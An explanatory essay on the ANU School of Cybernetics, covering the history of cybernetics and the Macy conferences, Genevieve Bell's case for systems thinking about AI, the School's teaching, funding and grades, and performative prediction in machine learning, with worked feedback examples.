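# The ANU School of Cybernetics and its use of historical cybernetics to understand AI

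## What cybernetics was, and how it came to ANU

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in the 1940s, when it brought together engineers, mathematicians, brain scientists and anthropologists. The School of Cybernetics at the Australian National University (ANU), in Canberra, uses this older field to understand artificial intelligence (AI). The School holds that an AI model is one part of a larger system that also includes its users, the organisations and rules around it, and the physical surroundings it affects, and that people should design and govern that system as a whole.

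### Steering and feedback

Wiener's 1948 book *Cybernetics* introduced the field to the public and defined it as "control and communication theory, whether in the machine or in the animal". He and his colleagues coined the word from the Greek *kybernetes*, meaning steersman. "Governor" comes from the same Greek word by way of Latin, and Wiener also had in mind James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 paper on governors, the devices that hold a steam engine at a steady speed.

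The idea grew out of work that Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow did early in the Second World War, when they were trying to predict where an aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. Extending the plane's path in a straight line works until the pilot starts to dodge. But his movements are limited, because too sharp a turn will knock him unconscious, and under the strain of combat he will probably do what he was trained to do. A person usually aimed the gun, and his habits also had to go into the mathematics. The special predictor turned out not to be worth building for anti-aircraft fire, but the work convinced Wiener and Bigelow that purposeful human action depends on what control engineers called feedback.

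In a feedback system, the output becomes part of the later input. Wiener's example was reaching for a pencil. A person doing this does not choose which muscles to contract. Sight and the sense of limb position continually indicate how far the hand still has to go, and the movement reduces that distance. If movement does work by feedback, it should fail as feedback machinery does. A ship's steering engine that corrects too sharply swings the rudder past its mark, then further past it the other way, until the mechanism breaks down. Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients behave like that, and he answered at once that some do. The condition is called purpose tremor and often accompanies injury to the cerebellum.

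Wiener took this as strong confirmation. A match with a condition doctors already knew is weaker evidence than a measured prediction, and in 1946 he and Rosenblueth sought one. They loaded a cat's thigh muscle until a tap set it contracting rhythmically, then calculated the rhythm with methods that engineers used for oscillating control systems. The calculation gave about 13.9 contractions a second. The observed rates ran from 7 to 30 and mostly fell between 12 and 17. The result was fairly close for a theory borrowed from machinery, but the observed rates varied widely, and Wiener wanted more experiments before publishing.

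A little arithmetic shows why the same mechanism can steady a system or wreck it. Take a room with a heater that can also cool, and suppose it checks the temperature at fixed intervals. Call the gap between the target and the room at check t the error, e(t). At each check the heater makes a correction equal to a fraction k of the gap, so the next error is

e(t+1) = (1 − k)e(t).

Start with the room 5 degrees too cold:

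| k | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 5 | −2.5 | 1.25 | −0.625 |
| 2 | 5 | −5 | 5 | −5 |
| 2.5 | 5 | −7.5 | 11.25 | −16.875 |

A negative error means the room is now too hot. After n steps the error is the starting gap times (1 − k)ⁿ, so it shrinks only when k is between 0 and 2. At k = 1.5 the heater overshoots but the temperature still settles, while at k = 2.5 each correction leaves the room further from the target temperature than before.

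The delay between checks causes the problem here. A heater that adjusted itself continuously, with no lag, would close the gap at any positive strength. Wiener blamed the same combination of delay and overly abrupt correction for the runaway rudder, and he noted that a badly designed thermostat can make a house's temperature swing violently. Feedback therefore doesn't guarantee safety, because its effect depends on how strongly the system responds and how old its information is.

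The heater also illustrates circular causality, in which each part of a loop affects the others and is affected by them. The heater changes the room's temperature, which in turn controls the heater. Some loops include a person. In Wiener's example of a railway signal tower, a signalman pulls levers that set switches and signals down the line. Because a switch may have frozen or snow may have bent a signal arm, each one has an indicator in the tower that shows its actual state, and the signalman acts on that. A description of the machinery alone would leave out the signalman, who makes the corrections. Of the book's examples, this one is closest to what the ANU School now says about AI.

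Engineers used feedback long before cybernetics. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, a historical commentary from SFI Press, the founding step was a 1943 paper by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow that generalised the idea, applying one analysis of purposeful behaviour to machines, animals and deliberate human action.

### The Macy conferences

Researchers discussed the new idea at the Macy conferences, ten interdisciplinary meetings that the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation paid for between March 1946 and April 1953. Warren McCulloch, who studied the brain's cortex at the University of Illinois medical school, chaired all ten. About twenty people would meet for two days of informal papers, argument and shared meals.

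The mathematicians included Wiener, John von Neumann and the young logician Walter Pitts. Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead came from anthropology, Kurt Lewin and Heinrich Klüver from psychology, and Lawrence Kubie from psychiatry. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, came to three of the later meetings as a guest. The word "cybernetics" first appeared in the title of the seventh meeting. Earlier meetings had titles such as "Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems", which the engineer Heinz von Foerster found unwieldy, so he proposed Wiener's new word instead.

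Only the last five meetings produced published proceedings (Umpleby, 2008, *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States*), so knowledge of the early ones is patchy. The fullest outline is the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences*, which draws on later historians. At the first meeting, von Neumann described digital computers, Wiener described self-regulating machines, and McCulloch argued that networks of simplified neurons could carry out formal logic. Bateson distinguished learning from learning how to learn, and asked whether a computer could do either.

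Some disagreements persisted. McCulloch and Pitts treated the brain as digital, a mass of on-off switches, while the physiologist Ralph Gerard kept insisting that it worked mostly in continuous quantities. In 1951 the physicist Donald MacKay wanted the theory of information to cover the meaning of messages, which Shannon's version left out. Participants who preferred to exclude meaning generally prevailed. In 1952 the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby presented his homeostat, a machine that adjusted itself until it reached a stable state, and Bigelow and Pitts pressed him on whether it really learned.

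The largest single topic at these meetings was whether a logic machine is a good model of both brain and computer, a question an AI researcher of the 1950s would have recognised. It took up 17 of roughly fifty discussions, according to a count the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy made later, which the American Society for Cybernetics reproduces. Another 11 dealt with human and social communication, and at most five with robots.

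The talk didn't lead to a common theory either. The biologist Max Delbrück, a guest in 1948, later called his meeting "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". Gerard complained in 1950 of inflated claims for the field, and neither Wiener nor von Neumann came to the last three conferences. When McCulloch had to write up what the group agreed on, he could say only that its members knew one another better and had learned "to fight fair in our shirt sleeves". Anyone who holds up Macy as a model today is recommending a way of arguing across disciplines, since the conferences left no finished method.

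The question of how an observer disturbs the thing observed came up only once, in 1949, when Kubie and Wiener discussed it. In the 1960s it became central to second-order cybernetics, the later form of the field, which counts the observer as part of the system. A second-order account of the heater would include the person who decided to measure temperature and chose the target. Tuddenham (2026) writes in *What Cybernetics Actually Is (And Why It Matters Now)* that observers "take part in the systems we describe".

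### Dartmouth

By then a rival programme had its own name, artificial intelligence. In August 1955 McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues asked for funds to bring ten men to Dartmouth College, in New Hampshire, for two months the following summer. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) rested on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, so precisely that a machine can simulate it. The four researchers expected that one summer's work could bring a significant advance on at least one of their problems. Dartmouth's *The Research Conference Where AI Began* treats the 1956 workshop as the birth of AI as a research field.

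The break with cybernetics was only partial. Shannon was one of the four proposers, and the proposal lists "neuron nets" among its seven topics, crediting Pitts and McCulloch for earlier work. The difference lies more in what each group studied. Wiener's examples are loops that pass through a machine and its surroundings, often including a person. The Dartmouth topics, such as language, abstraction and self-improvement, concern what a machine can do by itself, and McCarthy and his colleagues thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs. None of the seven topics deals with the people or institutions around the machine. Wiener, who was not among the proposers, warned in 1960 about machines pursuing purposes their makers did not intend.

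### From the 3A Institute to the School

Genevieve Bell, an Australian cultural anthropologist with a doctorate from Stanford, founded the ANU School. She argues that AI lost something valuable after the Macy conferences. Bell came to cybernetics from industry. She joined the chip maker Intel in 1998 and studied how people in different cultures use technology, and the company used her work in developing its products. Riley reported in *Expat Genevieve returns to Aust* that she was moving home to a post split between ANU and Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO.

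In 2017 she set up the 3A Institute (3Ai) at ANU with Data61. IPAA ACT's *Professor Genevieve Bell AO* describes its mission as building a new branch of engineering to take AI-enabled cyber-physical systems to scale "safely, sustainably and responsibly". Cyber-physical systems, such as driverless trucks and automated water networks, use computation to sense and act on the physical world.

The three As stood for autonomy, agency and assurance, and each had a set of questions that the ANU School of Cybernetics still publishes. Under autonomy, the institute asked whether engineers should make a system autonomous just because they can, and how an autonomous system differs from an automated one. Agency covered how much a system may decide without a person, whether a system that learns may change its own behaviour, and who has access to the override. Assurance covered law and public confidence,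 including whether existing rules are adequate when a system designed in one country is used in another. Staff later added interfaces, indicators and intent. The indicators questions include how the choice of performance measure might change a system's purpose. This is close to the point in second-order cybernetics about the person who picks the target.

The older theory can add to the override question. An override is a feedback loop that includes a person, so an engineer applying the heater arithmetic might ask how late that person's information arrives and how strong the correction is, as well as who controls the override. The institute's list does not go into that detail, and it leaves open how engineers should answer its questions.

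That was partly deliberate. Katherine Daniell, then one of the institute's senior academics, said in 2020 that the staff would "teach it into existence", trying out a curriculum on students and revising it, instead of designing the discipline on paper first. In *Building a new branch of engineering*, Daniell compared a multidisciplinary course to a salad, whose ingredients stay recognisable, and the hoped-for new discipline to a cake, whose ingredients can't be separated. She wrote that the result might be a radical departure or "just another turn of system science".

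The institute began with engineering for AI and later turned to cybernetics. It piloted a Master of Applied Cybernetics, and in January 2021 the whole institute became the School of Cybernetics, with Bell as its first director. The School says the institute's work led it to cybernetics. Its definition of the field is broader than Wiener's. He named the machine and the animal, while the School's *What is cybernetics?* lists computers, the human body, ecological systems, government and human cultures. Wiener did think communication held communities together, and he wanted anthropologists at Macy for that reason, but the worked mathematics in his book concerns signals and control mechanisms. Extending that mathematics to a government department is a much bigger step than extending it from a rudder to a cat's leg.

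As of late 2026, the School is part of ANU's College of Systems and Society, alongside the schools of computing and engineering, the Fenner School of Environment and Society, the Mathematical Sciences Institute and a centre for science communication. Daniell runs the School. ANU appointed her for two years from 25 March 2024, according to the School's *School of Cybernetics announces new Director*. The School's year-end review, *2025, Five Years in the Wild* (2025), called her Interim Director. By July 2026 her staff profile on the School's site, *Professor Katherine Daniell*, gave her title as Director, although another ANU profile still had "Interim" in its heading. Bell, who became ANU's vice-chancellor in January 2024 and resigned in September 2025, is now a Distinguished Professor in the same college, according to the World Economic Forum's *Genevieve Bell* profile.

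## The School's case, and what it has done with it

Bell made the case for reviving cybernetics to three audiences. She wrote *Why we need a cybernetic future* for engineers in 2020 and *Touching the future* for the general readers of *Griffith Review* in 2021. Later that year she gave the fullest version to public servants in her Garran Oration, *After the Pandemic*.

### The argument

Bell starts with the word "AI", writing that there is "not one AI so much as many" and that they run in power grids, railways, mines, lift shafts and food supply chains. How much harm a mistake does depends on where the software runs. A model that predicts demand wrongly might leave a lift on the wrong floor, or a suburb without electricity. Bell, Daniell and McLennan (2019) had already argued that officials shouldn't put all their effort into defining AI when they could be studying the systems that contain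 it.

Each of those systems joins technology to people and to a physical environment. Bell took her examples from two emergencies Australians had just lived through. In the bushfires of 2019–20, wind, smoke, firefighters and fire safety apps formed one system. In the pandemic, people noticed supply chains and vaccine distribution because these systems had stopped working. Computing also strains the environment. Bell cites an estimate, from a 2018 news feature in *Nature*, that the world's data centres used more than 200 terawatt hours of electricity a year, about 1% of global demand at the time.

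According to Bell, AI's founders lost three things in the move from cybernetics to Dartmouth: the idea of systems that include people and ecology, the idea of feedback, and the habit of questioning the world they were building. The loss of feedback is debatable, since machine learning relies on error correction. Bell quotes Mary Catherine Bateson, the daughter of Mead and Gregory Bateson: "We chose marketable gadgets in preference to a deeper understanding of the world".

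Bell argues that every system will "embody a politic", meaning a point of view about how things should work, because people decide how to put it together. Her examples include rules for electric car charging, the national broadband network and rebates for telehealth. A rule about where charging stations go also determines which drivers must travel furthest to reach one, whether or not anyone intended that. Anyone who builds or regulates a system should therefore ask where its boundaries are, what it depends on, how it came to be that way and whom it leaves out.

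Most of this would stand even if the history were wrong. If AI is part of systems that include people and places, those questions are worth asking whatever happened in 1956. The best practical support for them comes from the gaps Bell sees between today's professions. In her view, lawyers regulate technology they don't understand, and engineering teams put autonomous vehicles on roads without understanding the politics of transport. She is discussing AI built into machines on a large scale, not general intelligence.

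The argument is less developed on how asking questions leads to decisions. Bell approvingly recalled a colleague's advice to focus "less on problem solving and more on question asking". But an official who has identified everyone a system affects still has to choose between them when their interests conflict.

### Checking the history

In the 2020 essay, Bell writes that Wiener coined "cybernetics" in 1946, and that Mead and Gregory Bateson "created and curated" the Macy conferences with him in New York. Her date for the word is about a year too early. Wiener wrote in *Cybernetics* that the term dated back no further than the summer of 1947. The American Society for Cybernetics, whose summary of the meetings draws on the historian Steve Heims, also notes that Wiener had not yet applied the word to the subject when the first conference opened in March 1946.

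The conferences owed more to Frank Fremont-Smith, who ran the Macy Foundation's medical office, and to McCulloch. The American Society for Cybernetics' *The Coalescence of Cybernetics* traces them to a small gathering on hypnotism and conditioned reflexes that Fremont-Smith set up in 1942. Rosenblueth presented the ideas behind the 1943 paper there, and his talk excited McCulloch, Mead and Bateson. McCulloch began pushing for a follow-up at once. Bateson asked for one too when the war ended, but Fremont-Smith was already arranging it. *The Coalescence of Cybernetics* recommends Heims's 1991 book as the best single history of the conferences.

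Bateson did change who came. The original plan covered biology, neurophysiology and mathematics, and Fremont-Smith added social scientists on Bateson's recommendation. Bateson also organised a separate meeting for social scientists in September 1946, and he and Mead planned a day on language for the fifth conference. Without the two anthropologists, the Macy conferences might have looked much more like Dartmouth, so the correction only slightly weakens Bell's argument. By 2021 Bell had softened the claim herself, writing that the pair "curated in part". The location also needs a small correction, because the tenth conference took place in Princeton, New Jersey.

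Bell's account of what people discussed at Macy needs a larger correction. She describes "a clear and deliberate examination of the role of technology in our lives". But brains and logic machines were the largest topic, and no economist or political scientist came to any of the ten meetings, according to the American Society for Cybernetics. At the first meeting, the philosopher Northrop raised the idea of deriving an ethics from science, but he sensed little interest and rarely spoke again. The critical inquiry that Bell says AI lost interested only a minority at Macy too, and Wiener's 1950 book on cybernetics and society, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, is a better place to look for it.

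Bell's later work also separates the two fields less sharply. In the oration, she allows that one could call AI a direct product of cybernetics, which fits better with Shannon's presence at both Macy and Dartmouth.

### From fish traps to irrigation

Bell's fullest example, the Brewarrina fish traps, has no computers in it. The traps, known to their traditional owners as Ngunnhu, are long curves of dry-stone wall in the Barwon River in New South Wales, on the lands of the Ngemba people. The walls trap fish at different river levels, and stone pens keep the catch in cool running water. Estimates of the traps' age start at about 4,000 years, and some are far higher. Bell visited during the 2018 drought and decided that the stones mattered less than the system around them.

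The walls work only because their builders understood how the river moves and how the fish behave. People have to maintain them over many generations, and the site was also a meeting place where several Aboriginal nations held ceremonies and shared knowledge. One can read the maintenance as a slow feedback loop, in which each generation repaired and improved the walls after seeing how they had performed.

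The politics is clearest in what happened to the stones. Builders took many for the foundations of nearby buildings, and others were cleared to let paddle steamers through. Someone who saw the river as a transport route had drawn a boundary that left out the people fishing in it. The traps were also missing from the histories of Australian engineering that Bell learned at school.

The case illustrates well how a technical object can depend on people and a place, but it is weaker as a model for AI. Bell doesn't compare the traps with systems that had the same care and failed anyway, so an engineer can't learn from the case which feature made the traps last. Stone walls also change slowly enough for a generation to notice and respond. Software that alters its behaviour every few minutes leaves far less time for correction, and delay sent the heater in the earlier example out of control.

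Daniell and her colleagues have asked similar questions about modern water systems. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *New water governance research sheds light on the need for cybernetic approaches* (2023) gives the example of "smart" irrigation, which uses data from drones, satellites and farm sensors to schedule watering by crop, soil and weather. The obvious place to draw the system's boundary is around the farm, where the test is whether the farmer can grow the same crop with less water. Daniell asks whether the gain holds for the whole river basin.

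It may not, and some invented figures show why. Suppose that all the water a crop doesn't use drains back to the river, and that smart scheduling raises the share the crop uses from 70% to 87.5%. The amounts are in megalitres (millions of litres):

| | Taken from river | Used by crops | Drains back | Net loss to river |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old irrigation | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| Smart irrigation, same crop | 80 | 70 | 10 | 70 |
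| Smart irrigation, more crops planted | 100 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 87.5 |

If the farmer grows the same crop, the farm takes a fifth less water, but the river gains nothing because the amount draining back falls equally. If the farmer uses the saved water to plant more, the river ends up 17.5 megalitres worse off. The software works as intended in both cases. On a real farm, some of the wasted water evaporates or soaks away for good, so the outcome can be better, but nobody would know without measuring beyond the farm.

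The system also depends on satellites and weather data from outside the farm and, as Daniell points out, on the minerals, energy and water needed to keep the equipment going. It raises political questions about data too. Joseph Guillaume, a researcher who works with Daniell, says in the Australian Water Association's *Water futures research program hones in on responsible digitisation in irrigation* that people should control how others use their data, and that anyone who profits from it should share the costs and benefits. The people, animals and plants downstream are the easiest to overlook when the farm's watering schedule is set. Daniell also wants communities to ask whether they should resist such a system.

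The School's approach is most useful here, because moving the boundary reverses the verdict. But a hydrologist could reach the same conclusion with ordinary water accounting, without cybernetics. The research behind Daniell's comments, *Cyber-physical systems in water management and governance* (2023), is a peer-reviewed survey of existing applications. It argues for including social and ecological effects in design, but does not test that approach on a working river.

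### Questions, classes and cards

The 3A Institute's published questions are the nearest thing the School has to a method. In the 2019 version, Bell and colleagues began with context and boundaries, and called purpose the most important matter. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *About 3A Institute* lists intent last but describes it as "in some ways the first". The questions about intent are why a system exists, whom it serves, and what power relationship connects those who commission it, those who build it and those whose lives it affects. For the irrigation scheduler, these groups might be a water agency, a software company and a downstream town that nobody consulted.

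Some of the same staff tried to turn this into a framework for engineers in a 2020 book chapter, *Begin with the human*, by Williams, Nabavi and colleagues. The chapter deals with control systems, which regulate the behaviour of other systems, and with what changes when AI lets them learn and act without a person. It offers a way to think about trust and safety when people and machines work as a team, and demonstrates it on a historical example. This can show that engineers could use the framework, but finding out whether it makes a system safer would require a comparison with engineers who worked without it.

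Teaching has been the School's main activity. The institute had planned to run three years of case studies before offering a master's degree, but Bell thought the world would have changed too much by then and brought the degree forward. The School's *How do you teach a new branch of engineering into existence?* (2020) describes the first year. Sixteen students on scholarships started in February 2019, with support from Microsoft, KPMG and Macquarie Bank. They learned programming and hardware, built their own cyber-physical systems and studied others through industry cases. The course aimed to teach them to frame critical questions before they moved on to solving problems. Staff revised the curriculum using video diaries, surveys and workshops. Half the class wanted to go on to a PhD.

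The School also runs short workshops for people who will never take the degree. The best known, *LLMs Unplugged*, is a two-hour workshop that teaches public servants, educators and anyone else curious about AI how large language models work. Participants use "pen, paper, and dice" (*LLMs Unplugged*, 2025) instead of a computer. They start by counting which words follow which in a short text. In "the cat sat on the mat and the cat slept", "the" comes before "cat" twice and before "mat" once. To choose a word to follow "the", a participant could roll a die and write "cat" for a roll of 1 to 4 or "mat" for a 5 or 6, then look up what follows that word and roll again.

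The exercise conveys the central fact that a language model produces text by choosing likely next words. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *The computer-free guide to computer science and large language models* (2026), a report on a two-day event in August 2026, goes further and describes AI as "just some basic logic with a bit of probability mixed in". That describes the dice better than it describes a modern model, which replaces the tally sheet with a neural network that can take account of many thousands of earlier words. It's also a little odd that the most popular lesson at a school of cybernetics concentrates on the model and leaves out the system around it. Cole Cooney, who helps run the workshops, consistently sees participants gain confidence, though that doesn't show how much they understood.

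In September 2026 the ANU School of Cybernetics introduced a deck of cards for the centenary of Stafford Beer, the British cybernetician who applied the field to management. It collaborated on the deck with his daughter, Vanilla Beer. The School's news item features Beer's best-known maxim, "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID). The Cybernetics Society's *Putting on our CyBeer Goggles* recommends the maxim as a way to consider purpose objectively. By this maxim, if an irrigation scheme is sold as a way to save water but keeps leaving less in the river while growing more crops, its purpose is to grow more crops.

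The maxim addresses a weakness in the intent questions, which the people who commission a system can answer sincerely while being wrong about its effects. Taken literally, it goes too far, because fire brigades regularly cause water damage and nobody would call that their purpose. It works better as a prompt to compare a system's stated aim with its usual result, and one can make that comparison for the School too.

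### The record

The most detailed figures come from leaked ANU data reported by the journalist Julie Hare in *Inside cybernetics, ANU-style* (The Hare Report, 2026). She reports that 89 of the 121 people who have enrolled in the master's degree since 2019 have graduated, and calls this a 30% dropout rate. The other 32 are 26% of the total, and many of them may not have dropped out. Her source also counts 15 students enrolled this semester and eight who are active but not currently enrolled. If those 23 are among the 121, only nine people have left, or about 7%.

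The School's costs are harder to explain. According to documents cited by The Hare Report, the School received A$258,000 from fees, philanthropy and research in 2023 and spent A$7 million. The documents also give a cost of A$237,000 for each of 28.2 full-time-equivalent students, which implies total spending closer to A$6.7 million. Hare's sources attribute such discrepancies mostly to rounding, and income covered less than 4% of costs on either total. The per-student figure divides the whole School's expenses by its student numbers, so it overstates the cost of teaching a student if staff also spend time on research and public workshops. Scholarships also reduced fee income, which was deliberate in the first year.

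Even so, the gap is far larger than at ANU's School of Music, which lost about $22,000 per student on the same accounting. The School of Computing made a surplus of about $15,000 per student.

Woroni, ANU's student paper, used the same whistleblower's data to report that 91% of grades between 2019 and 2024 were high distinctions, the top grade. Another 7% were distinctions and 2% were credits, and no student failed or received a bare pass. ANU asked Woroni to retract the article. Woroni kept it, but in January 2026 amended it and apologised for not putting claims about scholarships, staff-to-student ratios and appointments in proper context.

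ANU told Woroni that small cohorts "often have higher grades". The claim has some merit, because the School chose its first class through several rounds of selection and strong students should do well. But small numbers alone make results vary more from year to year, and they don't explain why marks stayed near the maximum for six years. When nearly everyone gets the top mark, the School also can't use marks to find out which parts of an experimental course are working.

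The criticism of the School's research is vaguer. Woroni wrote that the School "produces little research", but did not count its publications or compare it with other schools. It did report that the School had 28 academic staff and 15 PhD students. Against this criticism, the water review had 19 citations in the Scopus database, the School's first PhD students graduated in January 2026, and The Hare Report accepts that many of the academics have substantial research careers. This is a modest list for a group that size, and a proper count of publications could make the School's record look better or worse.

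The School's best evidence of quality is that its master's degree passed a review in 2025 and was reaccredited for another five years. The School quotes unattributed comments from the review that the course is "absolutely exemplary" and that more universities "ought to be teaching this". This praise supports the School's case, but it concerns the course's design and is little evidence of what graduates later achieve.

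ANU told an Australian senator that cybernetics had taken the largest budget cut of any academic unit in its college, including a fall of about 30% in headcount. Leaked data in The Hare Report show a 21% fall in staff between 2023 and September 2025, with academic positions rising from 18 to 22 and support staff falling from 20 to 8. The percentages may differ because ANU's is based on headcount and The Hare Report's on full-time equivalents.

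A former senior academic gave Hare the strongest defence of the spending. ANU sets budgets for whole colleges, so a profitable school can subsidise one that loses money. Computing earns its surplus largely from undergraduates and international students, and has very few postgraduates. A small school could complement computing by attracting people from many disciplines into master's and research degrees.

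Universities fund plenty of good subjects this way. But the defence depends on graduates doing something valuable with the training, which for this School would mean building or governing AI systems better than they otherwise would have. In its 2025 review, the School listed a television role, a science communication award and an essay on AI literacy under alumni, but no AI system that a graduate had made safer.

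## How the School's view compares with machine learning and AI ethics

Most of today's AI comes from machine learning, in which a computer works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. A bank that wants to predict loan defaults starts with a fixed collection of past loans, each pairing facts about the applicant with what happened. It picks a loss, which is a formula that scores how wrong a prediction is. The computer then adjusts the model to make the average loss as low as it can. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write the goal as finding the θ that minimises

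E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D.

Here θ (theta) stands for the model's adjustable numbers, Z for one example, ℓ for the loss, E for the average, and D for the population the examples come from, which never changes.

Squared error is a common loss. If a model can give only one number, the mean of the outcomes always gives the lowest average squared error. For outcomes of 8, 10 and 12, predicting 10 gives an average of about 2.7, while predicting 11 gives about 3.7.

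The set-up has worked in large part because it is narrow. When the data and the loss are fixed, two teams can test their models on the same unseen examples and find out which is better, without having to agree on what intelligence is or what society needs. Language models are trained in the same way. The examples are stretches of text, the outcome is the next word, and the loss is high when the model gave that word a low probability. If the field had first tried to settle Bell's questions about boundaries and politics, it would probably have built much less.

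The drawback is that anything missing from both the data and the loss function has no effect on the result. For example, a model fitted to past loans does not account for how its own predictions will affect future borrowers.

### Did AI lose feedback?

Bell's claim that AI lost feedback is hard to defend as a statement about machine learning. Training is a feedback process, because the model's error determines the next correction to θ. If the corrections are too large, training overshoots and can run out of control, as the heater did.

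Neural networks, which most current AI uses, also come partly from cybernetics. In 1943 McCulloch and Pitts described a simplified neuron that takes on-or-off inputs and switches on when their combined strength passes a threshold. Their neuron didn't learn from its mistakes, so AI inherited the network's basic units from them more than the idea of feedback. Reinforcement learning is a better example of inherited feedback. A program acts, receives a reward or penalty, and changes its behaviour, so the loop passes through the program's surroundings, as Wiener's loops did.

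Some cybernetic work on networks was lost for reasons unrelated to Dartmouth. According to Alwis (2023), in *Investigating AI's Challenges in Reasoning and Explanation from a Historical Perspective*, Wiener steered Pitts towards a more realistic model of the brain, and Pitts wrote hundreds of pages on randomly connected networks. Pitts destroyed the manuscript after Wiener abruptly broke with McCulloch's group.

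Michael Jordan, a leading machine-learning researcher, wrote in a 2018 essay that Wiener's agenda had come to dominate the field under McCarthy's term, "artificial intelligence". His history conflicts with Bell's, but he reaches a similar conclusion. According to AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), he asks researchers to tone down the hype and develop AI as a human-centric engineering discipline. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026), a textbook for advanced students, also lists feedback control as useful background.

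Bell's best support comes from machine-learning researchers. Perdomo and colleagues wrote in 2020 that supervised learning, the branch that learns from examples with known outcomes, had neglected the effect of predictions on the things they predict. In *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data*, Rodemann and Bailie (2025) describe a recent "revival" of Wiener's ideas on stability and feedback, which implies that interest in them had lapsed. So the field kept using feedback within training, but its most widely used branch long ignored the feedback that runs through society. This loss is smaller than the one Bell describes, but it matters most for her argument.

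However, the missing idea predates cybernetics. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) traces it to work on economic forecasting in the 1920s, two decades before Wiener's book.

### When a model changes its own data

Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. For example, a bank charges a higher interest rate to an applicant it rates as risky, which makes default more likely. A forecast that a road will be clear can instead prove wrong, because drivers who hear it will fill the road. To account for these effects, the researchers replaced the fixed population D with D(θ), the population that results from using model θ. Companies usually cope by retraining, which means they collect new data, fit a new model, put it to use and repeat.

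One of Hardt's examples is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch. Suppose viewers would watch a certain video for 10 minutes without any promotion, and that each predicted minute earns it enough prominence to add ε (epsilon) minutes of real viewing. With squared error, each new prediction equals the latest average, so

θ(t+1) = 10 + εθ(t).

| ε | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | In the long run |
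|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | settles at 20 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.68 | grows without limit |
| −0.8 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 3.28 | settles at about 5.6 |

A negative ε describes a prediction that discourages the behavior it predicts, as a forecast of heavy traffic does. Each round multiplies the distance from the resting point by ε, much as each check multiplied the heater's error by 1 − k. At ε = 0.5 the final prediction is accurate, though the platform itself caused half of the 20 minutes. At ε = 1.2 viewing time would grow past 24 hours a day, so the straight-line formula would have to stop holding at some point on a real platform.

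Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that retraining settles on a single model if ε is less than γ/β. Here ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, β limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change, and γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards. For squared error in the video example, γ equals β, so the condition becomes ε < 1.

They also found cases where retraining fails if any one of these conditions isn't met. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least a half and 1 whenever it is lower. The retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever, much as a traffic service might keep sending everyone to whichever road was empty the day before.

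A model may achieve low error by steering people. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time when the model predicts 50%, and each 10-point increase in the prediction raises the real chance by 2 points. Retraining settles on a prediction of 75%, which is correct. But a model that predicts 83%, when the real chance is only 77%, has a slightly lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188), because the higher prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. A company that cared only about error would likewise have a reason to make its customers more predictable.

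The 2020 theorem covers only models with a fairly weak influence. Hardt, who was one of its authors, extended the theory to strong influence in July 2026. One of his methods adds a penalty of strength δ (delta) for large predictions, which turns the video example into

θ(t+1) = (10 + εθ(t)) / (1 + δ).

Retraining now settles as long as the size of ε is below 1 + δ. With ε = 1.2 and δ = 1, the predictions go from 0 to 5, 8 and 9.8, and eventually settle at 12.5. Viewers then watch for 25 minutes, so the change that makes the predictions stable also leaves them at half the true figure.

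The videos stay in the same order, though. A video that people would watch for only 5 minutes without promotion settles at 6.25, still half the other video's figure. Hardt concludes that even if clicks depend 90% on how the platform displays an item and 10% on its quality, retraining will eventually settle on quality.

That is reassuring only if every video gets the same boost. Hardt's formulas also allow the boost to vary, and then the ranking can be wrong. If δ stays at 1, and a 10-minute video has an ε of 0.5 while an 8-minute video has an ε of 1.2, perhaps because the platform made the second one, they settle at about 6.7 and 10. The video that people like less then ranks higher.

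The platform can also measure its own influence. In the run with ε = 1.2 and no penalty, the prediction rose by 12 and then by 14.4, and 14.4 divided by 12 is 1.2. The next prediction should then be 53.68. If it isn't, either the theory is wrong about that platform or viewers' tastes have changed, which Hardt acknowledges would invalidate the calculation.

Hardt applies similar reasoning to language models that learn partly from text written by earlier models. If 90% of each round's training text is synthetic and 10% is fresh human writing, the gap between the model and the human writing shrinks by a tenth each round and halves in about seven. If developers add data in the same proportions but also keep everything from earlier rounds, progress is much slower, and halving the gap eventually requires multiplying the number of rounds by about a thousand. The proof assumes unlimited data and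 perfect training, so it can't rule out "model collapse", in which repeated training on generated text makes a model's output less varied.

Rodemann and Bailie study a different loop, in which an algorithm selects or labels its own training data. In their illustration, a model learns to predict pipeline failures from 10,000 labelled examples, then labels more pipelines and trains on those labels. If the operator wants 95% confidence that the model's error on new pipelines exceeds its training error by no more than 0.2, the operator should stop after 153 self-labelled pipelines.

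These results are precise, but they offer little evidence about people. Perdomo and colleagues tested theirs on real credit data, but they wrote the rule for how applicants would react. Their theorem also assumes a loss with a single well-shaped minimum. Some of Rodemann and Bailie's theorems make the same assumption, which excludes multi-layer neural networks.

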